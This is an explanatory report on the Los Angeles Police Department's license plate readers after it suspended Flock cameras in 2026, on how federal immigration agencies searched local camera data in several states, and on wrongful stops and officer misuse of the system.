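The inspector general's first recommendation was to halt new plate readers and contracts, which the Commission adopted on July 14. If the department kept using the technology, its vendor agreements would have to include enforceable rules on security, privacy, access, retention and auditing. According to *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks*, Goddard and Gialamas promised that future agreements would be more transparent and follow city policy.

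The inspector general then invited residents to comment at a Zoom meeting on July 30 and accepted written comments until August 6 (Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General, *Public Listening Session*, 2026).

Second, the inspector general recommended annual audits of officers' access and a clear warning about misuse. The existing rule requires "periodic" audits, and a yearly deadline would make a missed one easier to notice. The proposal covers LAPD personnel but does not require checks on searches by the 15 outside agencies.

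The third recommendation was to create a standard way to record traffic stops that begin with an alert. The LAPD told someone who had requested such records that it had found none, according to correspondence published in MuckRock's *Locations ALPR (Los Angeles Police Department)*. Better records would let the city count how many drivers officers stopped because of an outdated hot list, and how many of those stops were high-risk. None of the three recommendations directly addresses how police agencies keep their hot lists current.

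## Did Los Angeles stop reading license plates?

No, the LAPD still had about 1,800 license plate readers from Axon and Motorola after it stopped using Flock's cameras in July 2026. In October, the City Council tried and failed to block a trial of 30 new Axon cameras on streetlights.

### What the LAPD kept

The inspector general's July count includes about 1,500 Axon readers inside patrol cars. Motorola supplied another 160 on poles, 140 on car roofs and seven on trailers. Flock's 138 cameras made up about 7 percent of the total.

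That percentage probably understates what the department lost. Flock supplied 46 percent of the department's pole cameras, and a camera at a busy freeway exit may read more plates in a day than a patrol car does. If the 138 cameras matched Flock's national average of roughly 5,500 reads a day, they recorded about 760,000 of the department's 3.5 million daily reads, or 22 percent. This estimate is rough because some of the cameras may not have been running when the inspector general counted the reads.

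The loss was limited to the west side, where all 138 Flock cameras were. The inspector general's list includes no Motorola pole cameras in the West Los Angeles area. A pickup leaving the Palisades in August would no longer have added a read to the LAPD's Flock records, but a patrol car behind it could still have read its plate.

Most of the remaining pole cameras are in the northwest San Fernando Valley, where Council District 12 paid for 100 of the 160. The district told residents in *Automated License Plate Reader Program Launches* (2024) that plate readers help find patterns in the traffic entering and leaving an area. The LAPD's system does not find these patterns automatically, but detectives can still look for them by hand.

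The other 60 are spread across 18 police divisions, with no more than eight in any division. The LAPD bought them with a federal counterterrorism grant from the Department of Homeland Security, which also oversees ICE. The inspector general did not report that the grant gave federal agencies any access to the reads.

### Could officers still search the old reads?

Leaving Flock created a problem because officers had used its application to search the license plate reads from Axon's patrol car cameras. Alerts could continue without Flock because officers received them through Axon's own application. Motorola's reads had a separate search application.

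It is unclear whether officers can still search the Axon reads. The department said in July that it would not use Flock until the two sides settled their differences, which seems to rule out Flock's search application as well as its cameras. But no written agreement covered using the application to search Axon's data, so that use did not necessarily end when the 2023 agreement expired. The department could also have found another way to search the data.

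Any loss of access may be temporary. Axon's system still stores the reads, so a new search tool could cover trips that drivers made before July 2026.

It is also unclear what happened to the reads on Flock's servers. ABC7 Los Angeles' *LAPD ending agreement with surveillance company Flock Safety* (2026) reported that the department would "lose access to those cameras," but losing access doesn't mean that Flock would switch them off or delete what they had recorded. News reports that the LAPD would regain access under a new contract suggest that Flock still had the data in July.

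The 2025 Flock agreement called for Flock to delete the LAPD's data when it ended, but the 2023 agreement let Flock keep using the recordings. If Flock keeps each plate read for the full five years, a read from the last day of the agreement will remain on its servers until July 2031.

### From a pause to a pilot

The Police Commission paused new plate readers and contracts on July 14. The inspector general held a public session on July 30, and on September 22 the Commission ended the pause for Axon by approving a free three-month pilot with the company.

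Under the plan, Axon's subcontractor Ubicquia would attach 30 cameras to the tops of streetlights and power them from the lights, according to MyNewsLA's *Council Committee Recommends Against Proposed ALPR Streetlight Pilot Program* (2026). The cameras would go in Council District 3, which includes Woodland Hills and Tarzana. The two police divisions that cover most of that area, West Valley and Topanga, had only five Motorola pole cameras between them. The pilot would greatly increase the number of cameras there but not replace those lost on the west side.

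*LAPD's ALPR Pilot Program Put On Hold by City Council* (Jany, 2026) reports that the agreement would allow the deployment of "hundreds" of devices. The pilot covers 30, so the higher figure may refer to a later expansion.

Dean Gialamas, the LAPD's chief information officer, called the pilot "a test of technology" to see whether it suited the department and the communities asking for it. The three-month pilot may be too short to tell whether the cameras reduce crime. It could still show how often the cameras help police find a stolen car, but only if officers record what happens after each alert. The inspector general found that officers often failed to do this.

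Ubicquia's role also makes it less clear that Los Angeles was moving away from Flock. In San Diego, Ubicquia holds the contract for streetlight cameras and uses Flock as its plate reader subcontractor. The City of San Diego (2025) wrote that concerns about Flock had made it worth reviewing other companies. In Los Angeles, Axon holds the contract and Ubicquia installs the cameras. Flock has no role in the published descriptions of the pilot, but San Diego's experience is a reason to check subcontractors' access to the data as well as the main vendor's.

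### How the new terms compare with Flock's

The department changed its plate reader policy along with the pilot. MyNewsLA's *LA City Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts* (2026) lists changes that are much stricter than the 2023 Flock agreement:

| | Flock agreement, 2023 | Flock loan in the Palisades, 2025 | Axon pilot and new LAPD policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Flock kept rights to the data | LAPD owned the data | City owns the data |
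| Use and sharing | Flock could use data for any purpose | Flock could not sell data, but could anonymize it and train software on it | No unauthorized secondary use and no sharing |
| Retention | Flock stored reads for five years | Flock stored reads for five years | LAPD plans to shorten officers' access |

City ownership is a clear improvement on the 2023 Flock agreement, but Axon's earlier contract already provided for it. The inspector general found gaps in that contract concerning retention, searches and sharing with other police agencies.

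The ban covers only "unauthorized" secondary use, so it doesn't apply to secondary uses the city authorizes. In 2025, the LAPD expressly allowed Flock to train software on anonymized data, and a ban worded this way would not have prevented that training. A flat ban on training AI, which the department sought from Flock in July, would be stronger.

The promise not to share data probably applies to Axon and not to the LAPD. The department already had agreements to share license plate reads with 15 other California police agencies, and in late October council members were still debating who should oversee that sharing. Those agreements may matter as much to drivers as the limits on Axon do.

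The department told the council that it planned to reduce the "time frame" in which officers have access to plate reads. This most likely means that ordinary searches would no longer cover a full two years of reads. That would protect drivers less than deleting the older reads, because the department could still retrieve them from storage.

The department also plans to let fewer officers see the data, and Jany reports that the proposed contract includes regular audits. On October 16, Chief Jim McDonnell sent all personnel a notice about the new guidelines. Four days later, Gialamas told council members that the department was already putting many of the safeguards into practice. Some of these safeguards could therefore cover the existing cameras as well as the 30 new ones.

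A stricter verification rule could affect drivers stopped because of an outdated hot list. The older policy required officers to "attempt to verify" a record before a stop. In October, Commander Randy Goddard said an officer "must verify the plate and confirm" its status through an independent source before acting. If officers do this by calling the agency that reported the car stolen, they could catch some of the errors behind the 161 alerts for cars that weren't stolen.

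### Why a 9–6 vote did not stop the pilot

On October 6, the City Council voted 10–4 to take up the Commission's decision, which put the pilot on hold. Councilmember Hugo Soto-Martínez and Council President Marqueece Harris-Dawson had introduced the motion. Bob Blumenfield, John Lee, Traci Park and Monica Rodriguez voted against it.

Two weeks later, the council's Public Safety Committee voted 3–2 to recommend a veto. Soto-Martínez, Nithya Raman and Curren Price voted in favor. Lee, who chairs the committee, and Park had wanted to send the pilot to the full council without a recommendation.

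On October 27, the full council voted 9–6 to veto the pilot and send it back to the Commission. A veto needed ten votes, so the pilot could proceed (Rainey, 2026, *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*). Harris-Dawson, who had helped bring the decision before the council, opposed the veto, which would have passed with his vote.

Soto-Martínez wanted three protections in place before the cameras went up, according to MyNewsLA's *Divided Council Approves License Plate-Reader Pilot Program for LA* (2026): an independent audit of how the LAPD and outside agencies had used plate data, Commission oversight of any external sharing, and tighter limits on how many LAPD personnel could use the system.

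The inspector general found that the LAPD rarely checked searches, which is good support for the request for an audit. New rules can limit future searches but cannot show whether anyone misused the system before.

Soto-Martínez's District 13 office had also warned in July that a mistaken alert could lead officers to approach a law-abiding resident as if that person were a dangerous suspect. Councilmember Eunisses Hernandez said the council had heard promises of oversight and accountability, but that no policies backed them up. She accused colleagues of condemning federal immigration enforcement while expanding surveillance that could put immigrant families at risk.

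Park argued that the cameras would not use facial recognition, identify drivers or passengers, or record anyone's immigration status. But police or immigration agents could still use the plate numbers the cameras collect to find a car's registered owner.

Ubicquia's website describes AI systems that recognize pedestrians as well as vehicles and plates. Gialamas told the council that the LAPD's plate readers do not include "any person-focused analytics." Both could be true if those features are off in the pilot, but the city would need to check how Axon and Ubicquia set up the cameras.

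Park also said the technology helped keep communities like Pacific Palisades safe, and that the LAPD needed it because the department was struggling to recruit and keep officers. Blumenfield, who represents the pilot area, said the city had already spent time and money preparing for the cameras. He praised the department for fixing problematic provisions and offered to support a separate review of its policy. In effect, he wanted the council to examine the rules during the pilot, while Soto-Martínez wanted it to examine them before the pilot began.

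Lee also asked for an audit, but of the pilot's results. It would cover privacy, security, retention and access, and identify every organization with direct or indirect access to the data. He wanted the Commission to confirm that safeguards were in place before the pilot was expanded or made permanent. Unlike the audit Soto-Martínez had requested, Lee's would not examine the LAPD's earlier searches.

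A three-month pilot would have run until late January 2027 even if Ubicquia had installed the cameras on the day of the vote. The 30 cameras would add less than 2 percent to the number of plate readers the department kept.

### The larger Axon contract and the talks with Flock

In September, the Police Commission voted 3–0 for a much larger Axon deal, a ten-year, $235 million contract. *LAPD ALPR Pilot Approved as Axon Tech Deal Heads to City Council* (2026) reported that the contract would go to the council next. The October votes concerned the separate streetlight pilot, and by early December no council vote on the larger contract had been reported.

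The new contract appears to follow Axon's 2016 agreement for body cameras and Tasers, which was due to expire on July 31, 2026. Axon also supplies the in-car readers, which make up more than four-fifths of the readers the LAPD kept. If the larger contract covers them, its terms will affect far more of the department's plate reading than the pilot will. Motorola's contract lasts until June 21, 2027.

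On July 15, Fortune (2026) reported that the LAPD was reworking its partnership with Flock to include stronger privacy protections. *Want to weigh in on LAPD's use of license plate readers?* (Barajas, 2026) reported on July 23 that the two sides were still negotiating. By early December, neither side had announced a new agreement, and the department had not said the talks were over.

In October, Gialamas said the Axon contract would serve as the template for all plate reader vendors. Flock could return on those terms if the Commission approved. But the department may need Flock less if the Axon pilot succeeds. Morano (2026) reported on December 4, in *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*, that Fresno has already chosen to replace its Flock cameras with Axon's.

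## How did immigration agencies reach local camera data?

Some police departments gave immigration agents direct access to their cameras. Flock gave them access to others through federal pilot programs, and local officers ran searches when federal agents asked. Many cities also had sharing settings much broader than their officials realized, which let outside agencies search their cameras.

The agencies involved belong to the Department of Homeland Security and include ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). ICE's investigative branch, Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), has traditionally handled crimes such as drug and human trafficking. CBP includes the Border Patrol.

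### Departments that gave the Border Patrol access

A federal agency with a Flock account can ask a police department to share its cameras. If the department's administrator accepts, federal agents can search its license plate reads themselves.

The University of Washington Center for Human Rights looked for such arrangements in Washington State. In July 2025 it began sending public records requests to 48 agencies that used Flock, and 35 provided records. The researchers asked for each agency's list of the outside organizations it shared with and its log of outside searches. An agency with the Border Patrol on its list had apparently given it access, but if the Border Patrol appeared only in the log, it had gained access some other way.

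Eight agencies shared camera data directly with the Border Patrol at some point in 2025, including the Benton County sheriff and the police in Auburn and Yakima. The lists were not always reliable. According to one Yakima document, sharing began at 6:03 p.m. on May 19, but a less detailed list from the same day omits the Border Patrol.

Departments can also share data directly through other companies' systems. Police in Chico, California, gave 20 federal agencies access to data from their Motorola readers, according to American Community Media's *Chico PD Granted ICE, Border Patrol, Access to Its ALPR Data*. The agencies included the Border Patrol and ICE's investigative and deportation branches.

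### Flock's federal pilots

The logs of ten other Washington police departments contained Border Patrol searches that the departments had not explicitly authorized. In Renton, for example, the Border Patrol ran two searches on June 23, 2025, and gave "usbp" as the reason. Agents sometimes cited crimes such as narcotics trafficking, but other times wrote only "investigation" or "targeting." The Border Patrol had searched the cameras of 17 of the 22 agencies whose logs the center obtained.

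Flock had been running an undisclosed program with Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), though neither agency had a contract with the company. In August 2025, after a Colorado news outlet found that CBP had searched cameras whose owners had not meant to share data with federal agencies, Langley (2025) acknowledged "limited pilots" with both agencies in *Ensuring Local Compliance* and said some of Flock's public statements had been inaccurate. Flock said the pilots were meant to help fight human trafficking and fentanyl distribution, KSHB reported.

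Flock said that CBP sent sharing requests to individual departments and that many accepted. 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*, which used data from three police departments, reported that CBP regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras, about as many as Flock had in the whole country. One department said it had not known it was sharing with CBP.

Another possible explanation is that someone in each of the ten Washington departments ticked the box for National Lookup, as reportedly happened in Syracuse, New York. The records did not include that setting, so the researchers could not tell whether Flock had given the Border Patrol access or the departments had done so unknowingly.

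The timing also does not settle whether the pilots were responsible. The last Border Patrol searches the center found were on August 24, the day before Langley said Flock had paused the pilots. That fits with the pilots being responsible, but many of the logs ended in July or August.

### The Illinois audit

In June 2025, Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias announced an audit of Flock's data sharing. His office examined a sample of 12 local police agencies and found that U.S. Customs and Border Protection had access to cameras on Illinois roads. He called this "a clear violation of the state law" and ordered Flock to shut it off, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias' Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law*.

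The office also said that Flock lacked proper safeguards and that its leaders had not known about the CBP pilot, according to *State says Flock Safety broke the law* (2025). In ABC7 Chicago's *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out*, Flock's chief legal officer blamed a communication error.

Flock disputes that it broke Illinois law, which restricts the use of plate data for immigration investigations. Company spokesperson Holly Beilin told Illinois Times that CBP might have used the information to investigate human trafficking or something else unrelated to civil immigration enforcement. WSB-TV noted that Giannoulias did not say CBP had been looking for immigration information. The audit is therefore good evidence that CBP had access to the data, but weaker evidence that CBP used the data to find immigrants.

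Weeks later, Giannoulias's office found that CBP also had access to plate data from Forest Park, a Chicago suburb, through a system from another company, Motorola. Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias' Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data* reported that the office directed Motorola to help shut off that access.

### Local officers who searched for federal agents

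Federal agents could still ask local police for help after Flock paused the pilots. The Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access* (2025) quotes attorney Michael Soyfer as saying the pause would do "very little."

An immigration agent without access to Flock's network can call or email an officer who has it and ask for a search. The officer types in the plate and a reason, then passes on the results. The audit log names the officer's department, so the reason the officer typed may be the only sign of federal involvement.

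Police around the country searched Flock cameras for ICE, which had no contract with the company. 404 Media showed this in May 2025, using search logs that activists had requested from an Illinois police department. The Barbed Wire (2025) found that several Texas agencies had run immigration-related searches.

In Washington state, a user at the Yakima County sheriff's office ran two searches on May 23, 2025, and gave the reason as "ICE." The searches covered 89 networks, and the University of Washington researchers found them in the logs of at least ten other agencies. The researchers also cite the blog DivestSPD, which reported that HSI agents and others had emailed police mailing lists that June to ask for Flock searches. Officers from several departments in western Washington ran the requested searches.

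HSI also investigates crimes unrelated to immigration, so its involvement in a search does not prove that the search was about immigration. But by 2025 the government had reportedly diverted about 90 percent of HSI's investigators to help with deportations, which makes the agency's criminal work a weaker reason to assume that a search had another purpose.

Police in much of the country can legally help ICE in this way. Giaritelli (2026) reports in *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* that more than 2,300 departments assist the agency, and that their help can include sharing Flock data. So even if a city forbids its own officers to help ICE, officers elsewhere who are allowed to help may still search its cameras. The ACLU of Colorado said police logs recorded more than 1,400 searches of Denver's data for ICE since June 2024. In Virginia, WVTF (2025) reported nearly 3,000 searches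 with immigration-related terms in the logs of Bridgewater and Mecklenburg County.

### How San Francisco's data passed through a partner

San Francisco police had allowed the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which shares information among law enforcement agencies, to search data from their license plate cameras. The center let analysts from the Western States Information Network use its access at night. When federal and out-of-state agencies asked those analysts for help, the analysts searched San Francisco's data.

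California law bars police from sharing plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies. But the searches came through a California partner that San Francisco had approved, so the city's sharing settings did not block them. Police Chief Derrick Lew said the analysts had not known about the law, according to the minutes of the San Francisco Police Commission (2026).

A routine police audit in May 2026 found 299 of these searches over about a year, or 0.005 percent of the total, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. That percentage implies that police and their partners searched San Francisco's cameras about six million times a year. Each improper search also covered between 531 and 763 other agencies. Lew cut off both organizations.

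The police said none of the requests came from ICE or any other part of Homeland Security. Mission Local (2026) reported that the requesting agencies included the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Forest Service, with reasons ranging from homicide to poaching. Immigration agencies could still have received the information secondhand. The IRS, for example, agreed in 2025 to share data with ICE and sent it addresses for about 47,000 people. Mission Local did not report that the IRS had passed on any plate reads.

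The audit followed a much larger breach, in which San Francisco police let out-of-state agencies search the city's data 1.6 million times in 2024 and 2025. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained in a letter with the ACLU that the police had not explained how those agencies got access.

### The settings Mountain View missed

Mountain View, a city in Silicon Valley, had told Flock to block all sharing outside California. Agencies within the state were supposed to get approval from the police chief or someone the chief had chosen. The city turned on its first camera on August 14, 2024, and federal agencies had access to it through a nationwide search setting until that November.

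The City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) says Flock turned on the setting without the police department's permission or knowledge. The federal agencies that gained access included two offices of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, two Air Force bases and a national recreation area. None was an immigration agency. Flock kept no records from that period, so it could not determine whether any of the searches returned plate data.

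A separate setting let police throughout California search 29 of Mountain View's 30 cameras without the required approval. It was on from the start of the program until the department turned it off 17 months later, on January 5, 2026, according to Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026). According to Berkeley's Police Accountability Board, more than 250 agencies made about 600,000 unauthorized searches. That figure includes searches for every purpose, so we cannot tell from it how many were for immigration agents.

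The city said its police department found the problem through its own audit, but Mountain View Voice's *Mountain View police turn off license plate cameras after data sharing breach* (2026) said the discovery followed the newspaper's public records request. The statewide setting went unnoticed for more than a year.

Other departments may not have been reviewing their audit logs, which could have exposed improper sharing. When the University of Washington researchers asked for records of outside searches, Arlington, Everett, Kent, Medina and Tukwila refused, arguing that the logs were not public records because the agencies had not reviewed them.

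### How Dayton's safeguards failed

Dayton, Ohio, had tried to set limits before the cameras went up. A 2021 ordinance required a public hearing, an impact report and a written policy before police could acquire new surveillance technology. At the hearing on plate readers, residents warned that the safeguards were inadequate. The city commission voted 3–2 in July 2022 to approve the cameras.

The impact report committed the police department to three safeguards. The commander of the department's Support Services Division, or someone the commander chose, would approve any sharing with outside agencies. The department would document that those agencies would not use the data for immigration enforcement, and it would notify the city commission about each sharing arrangement.

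The commander turned on automated sharing without setting up any of these procedures. Outside agencies could then include Dayton's data in their searches without asking the city. The plan had depended heavily on the commander, who was responsible for approving outside access.

Major Jason Hall took over the division in June 2025 and noticed in October that far more agencies than expected had access to the camera data. The department stopped sharing outside Ohio in November but kept sharing with other Ohio agencies until April 7, 2026.

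Meanwhile, Dayton received a grant for 27 more cameras. When residents raised concerns at a commission meeting in January, Hall and Police Chief Kamran Afzal replied that the city's contract with Flock had provisions against immigration searches, according to WOSU's *Dayton suspends automated license plate readers after 'egregious' data sharing violations* (2026). By then, the department had known for about three months that its data sharing was too broad.

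On May 1, Afzal announced that the department was suspending its fixed cameras and would not go ahead with the expansion. An internal review had found that at least 140 outside agencies had run about 7,100 searches with immigration-related reasons. Biometric Update reported that the Border Patrol ran 3,703 of them, or just over half. The sheriff's office in Lowndes County, Georgia, ran another 779. The remaining agencies averaged about 19 searches each.

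The review found no sign that Dayton officers had misused the data or intentionally helped immigration agents. Afzal attributed the failure to "user error" rather than the system. The commander had already left the department. WOSU (2026) reported that Mayor Shenise Turner-Sloss and Commissioner Darryl Fairchild, who both voted against the cameras in 2022, called for the city to release more information and review the city manager's performance.

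The cameras stayed on their poles after the suspension, and residents asked whether they were still recording. City workers covered them with black trash bags. Fortune (2026) reported that by early June, Dayton had set aside an extra $30,000 to audit the camera data. In November, Fairchild said the city had hired an outside law firm to investigate, according to WHIO's *Dayton hires outside law firm to investigate Flock camera misuse* (2026). City leaders had not decided whether to bring the cameras back.

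### Why a search does not prove a match

Dayton's log includes searches that found nothing in the city's data, so the 7,100 searches don't show how many records immigration agents received from Dayton. If a Border Patrol agent searches thousands of networks, including Dayton's, for the silver pickup, the search appears in Dayton's log even if the pickup has never been to Ohio. The log entry would look the same if one of Dayton's cameras had photographed the truck the day before.

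Lew said of the San Francisco searches, "We don't know of those queries what generated a real hit," according to KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'* (2026). Repeating the Dayton searches would probably no longer show which ones produced hits. The city keeps plate reads for only 30 days, so most of those the agents could have seen in 2025 were gone before Afzal's announcement.

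Adding up the totals from different cities would also count some searches more than once, because a single nationwide search can appear in the logs of Dayton, Denver and a town in Virginia. The two searches from Yakima County appeared in at least ten other agencies' logs.

Immigration-related searches were a small share of the total in Columbus, Ohio, where a comparison is possible. Police there found up to 15,577 searches that might have been related to immigration, including 20 by the city's own officers, according to WYSU's *Ginther orders Columbus police to stop statewide sharing of Flock cameras* (2026). That is about 0.08 percent of the almost 20 million searches reported in WYSU's *Columbus begins covering up the city's 65 Flock cameras* (2026).

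These counts rely on the reasons officers type for their searches, so there could be more immigration searches than the logs show. But many of the known searches may have found nothing.

### Did cities or Flock control the sharing?

Flock Safety says its customers control who can search their cameras. In its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025), the company said it never enrolls agencies in automatic sharing and never shares their data without their knowledge or permission. It accused the University of Washington researchers of factual errors and said they had not contacted it. The statement did not explain how the Border Patrol came to search camera data from the ten departments that had not explicitly authorized it.

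The Dayton case supports Flock's argument, since the police chief said that the department was at fault. The Mountain View case contradicts it, because the city said Flock had turned on the nationwide setting without permission, and Flock took responsibility in March 2026 for similar disclosures in California. The federal pilots support the argument only in part. Many departments may have accepted CBP's requests, but Flock had not told the public about the program, and at least one department did not understand what it was sharing.

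Flock also says that federal sharing is off by default and that it has removed federal agencies from National Lookup and the statewide version. This makes accidental sharing with federal agents less likely, but it does not explain the searches made before the change, and a local officer can still run a search for ICE.

After the San Francisco audit, Flock spokesperson Paris Lewbel told KTVU that the system had not malfunctioned and that the searches came from authorized users. Lewbel said the audit logs had allowed police to find the problem, adding, "This is how accountability is designed to work." The logs did help police find the searches, but only after they had been going on for about a year.

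### What Los Angeles checked

The LAPD has not reported finding any searches of its data by immigration agents. Its main evidence on this is a check of search terms requested by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General. The check found neither "ICE" nor "immigration."

The inspector general dates that check to July 2025 but also suggests that concern over a 2026 audit in Mountain View prompted it. The two accounts cannot both be right. If the 2025 date is correct, the check did not cover the last year of the LAPD's agreement with Flock.

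The choice of search terms was a bigger weakness, because a check for the word "ICE" would miss searches logged under "HSI" (Homeland Security Investigations), which is part of ICE. A log from the Riverside County sheriff covers 491,000 searches between April 28 and May 30, 2025, by agencies with access to the county's Flock cameras. The Markup's *California police are illegally sharing license plate data with ICE* (2025) reports that the LAPD was among ten agencies that had searched the data for ICE. Officers at these agencies often gave "HSI" as the reason.

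Officers gave vague reasons such as "investigation" for more than 64,000 of the searches in the Riverside log, or about 13 percent. Some abbreviations were also ambiguous. The Riverside sheriff's office, for example, said four of its searches marked "hsinvest" were for narcotics investigations and did not involve a federal agency.

The Riverside log is evidence that LAPD officers searched another county's cameras for federal agents, but it does not show whether anyone searched Los Angeles cameras for them. To find out, the LAPD would need to examine searches by its 15 partner agencies, which it does not regularly do, and any other outside searches in its Flock logs. The LAPD declined to answer questions about the Riverside records in June 2025 and declined to comment on sharing data with ICE or the Border Patrol when CalMatters (2025) asked again that October.

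## What errors and misuse have come to light, and how has Flock responded?

Police outside Los Angeles have stopped and jailed innocent people after relying on Flock's cameras, and officers have used the system to follow former partners. In most of the well-documented cases, the camera's photograph was accurate, and the problem was a wrong hot list entry, an investigator's reasoning or an officer's motives. The changes Flock has announced since August 2026 mainly address abuse by officers and do much less about the other problems.

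### A plate lost in Los Angeles, a stop in Minnesota

On June 28, 2026, four police cars boxed in a Range Rover outside a store in Plymouth, a suburb of Minneapolis. The driver was Joel Feder, an auto journalist who was testing the car and was out running errands with his wife. Feder wrote in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over ‘Stolen’ Plates* that the officers had their hands on their guns. One told him that police had been tracking the car for days but kept losing it because he parked it in his garage.

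The mistake began at a photo shoot in Los Angeles, where Jaguar Land Rover lost a New Jersey manufacturer's plate numbered 3403DTM. These plates print the second pair of digits, here 03, smaller than the rest, and the loss went into the police database as 34DTM. The Plymouth Police Department's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the entry to the LAPD but leaves unclear whether the company or the police omitted the small digits.

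Feder's plate was 3410DTM. Flock's camera photographed it clearly, but Flock's software still matched it to the five-character entry. Either the software did not read the small digits or it accepted a partial match. Flock's chief executive, Langley, has since written that the company trains its software on plates with undersized characters, so the first explanation would mean the software failed at something Flock says it trains the software to do.

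The officer who received the alert checked it by looking up 34DTM in the FBI's national crime database, where he learned that the LAPD had reported the plate lost, not stolen. But he was searching for the same wrong number, so the lookup could not reveal the error. Comparing the five-character entry with the seven-character plate in the photograph would have revealed it.

The error also affected other drivers. The officer told Feder that police were tracking four more cars with similar plates around Minnesota that week. In Nebraska, police pulled over another auto journalist in a Range Rover, according to a list of errors kept by the Institute for Justice (2026). Pickup Truck Talk reported that Jaguar Land Rover later told auto journalists it had reported only one specific plate missing.

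Flock's audit log is little help with errors like this, because it records searches and an alert doesn't require one.

Langley says Flock's safeguards result in fewer than nine "human-reported errors" per million alerts. That figure includes only errors someone reported, and Langley does not say whether it covers alerts in which the camera read the plate correctly but the record was outdated. In Los Angeles, officers recorded 161 cars that weren't stolen among about 50,180 alerts from Axon's cameras, or roughly 3,200 per million. The two figures come from different systems and probably count different things, but drivers face both kinds of error.

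### Similar cars, wrong suspects

On October 4, 2025, a Dodge Durango made an unsafe lane change on Interstate 4 in Volusia County, Florida, and caused a crash that killed three people. The driver fled. The Florida Highway Patrol began to suspect Lindsey Isaacs, a 23-year-old who drove a black Durango, after a Flock camera placed it near the scene. Officers impounded the SUV and arrested her six months after the crash, when she tried to get it back, according to *Flock Camera Error Led To Innocent Florida Woman’s 13 Days In Jail* (2026).

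Other evidence pointed to a different car. Reason (2026) reported that investigators had found maroon paint on the struck vehicle, and that a witness had described a maroon vehicle with a partial plate number that did not match Isaacs's. Her attorney compared times and distances to show that she could not have been at the scene when the crash happened. Prosecutors dropped the charges after she spent 13 days in jail. The authorities later charged another woman, who they say was driving a maroon Durango.

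Reason says Isaacs's car had no visible damage, but The Civil Rights Lawyer's *Wrong Woman Jailed 13 Days For Triple Fatal Crash* says investigators reported damage consistent with the crash. Damage would make the investigators' suspicion easier to understand, but it would not explain the paint or the plate.

Investigators gave too much weight to the fact that Isaacs drove the same model of car. She had been on the highway that night, but so had many other people. None of these accounts suggests that Flock's camera misread anything, although headlines described a camera error.

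San Diego police made a similar mistake in November 2025, according to a lawsuit described in Ars Technica's *Man jailed for a month* (2026). They were looking for a red Alfa Romeo and a man in a gray hoodie after an attempted carjacking at gunpoint, and they didn't have even a partial plate number. They arrested Hugo Parra, who was wearing a white hoodie and riding in a friend's car that roughly fit the description. Police used Flock's record of the car to justify the arrest, but that record placed the car five miles from the crime and could have cleared him.

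In Columbine Valley, Colorado, an officer relied on Flock images to accuse Chrisanna Elser of stealing a package. He told her, "Nothing gets in or out of the town without us knowing about it," and yelled at her over the phone when she said she had evidence of her innocence, according to 404 Media's *Cop Used Flock to Wrongfully Accuse a Woman*.

An audit log would show that officers had searched for a black Durango or a red Alfa Romeo, but not what they concluded from the results.

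### Officers who searched for people they knew

On July 6, 2026, the Georgia Bureau of Investigation, or GBI (2026), arrested five former police officers from Albany, Georgia. It charged them with 21 counts of misusing license plate data, ranging from one to 11 per officer, and each also faces a charge of violating the oath of office. The Albany police had found the officers' searches in an internal audit of the Flock system and on June 25 asked the GBI to investigate. The GBI said the officers had used plate data for "non-law enforcement purposes" but did not say whom they had looked up.

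The cameras and records worked as designed in Albany, and the officers had valid accounts. Police found the misuse by examining the log of past searches. Flock (2026) says its Audit Assistance tool, which flags unusual activity, helped them identify and document it.

Other officers went unnoticed for much longer. In August, Florida police arrested an officer accused of searching for his estranged wife's car more than 700 times without authorization between September 2024 and June 2026, Fortune reported. That is about one search a day, and each would have left an entry in the log.

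The people whom officers look up cannot see these entries. The Philadelphia Inquirer, reprinting an investigation by The Washington Post, described a Georgia woman whose former partner, a small-town police chief, texted her about her trips to the grocery store and the doctor. She installed cameras at home and asked a mechanic three times to search her car for trackers. She learned how he was tracking her only when he told her he was using Flock.

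Poor account management made some of the misuse easier. After an audit at the Effingham County sheriff's office, the Georgia Bureau of Investigation charged a former employee with stalking and misuse of a plate reader system. Investigators said he could still use the office's Flock account after he left (GBI, 2026). The Savannah police department fired six employees accused of searching for friends and family and of letting an officer from another agency use the city's system, according to AP's *Flock makes changes amid backlash over license plate reader network* (2026).

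The Post found at least 50 officers accused of misusing plate readers, 46 of whom had used Flock's, according to Tech Brew's *Flock’s CEO admits to an abuse problem*. Later counts are higher, and the Institute for Justice lists well over 100 incidents, though its total also includes wrongful stops. These counts cover only the cases that came to light, so they can't show how common misuse is. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) noted that several Georgia departments announced arrests after Flock introduced its audit tool, which suggests that earlier misuse had gone undetected.

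Some police departments let officers keep using Flock's system even after receiving warnings about misuse, according to the Post's reporting in Slashdot's *Rogue Police Officers Have Turned Flock's Nationwide Camera Network*.

### Searches over an abortion and protests

The nationwide search from Johnson County, Texas, that appeared in the police log in Prosser, Washington, covered 83,000 cameras. It was for a woman who had had an abortion, which the officer entered as the reason for the search. The Institute for Justice (2026) says a deputy ran the search at the request of the woman's abusive partner.

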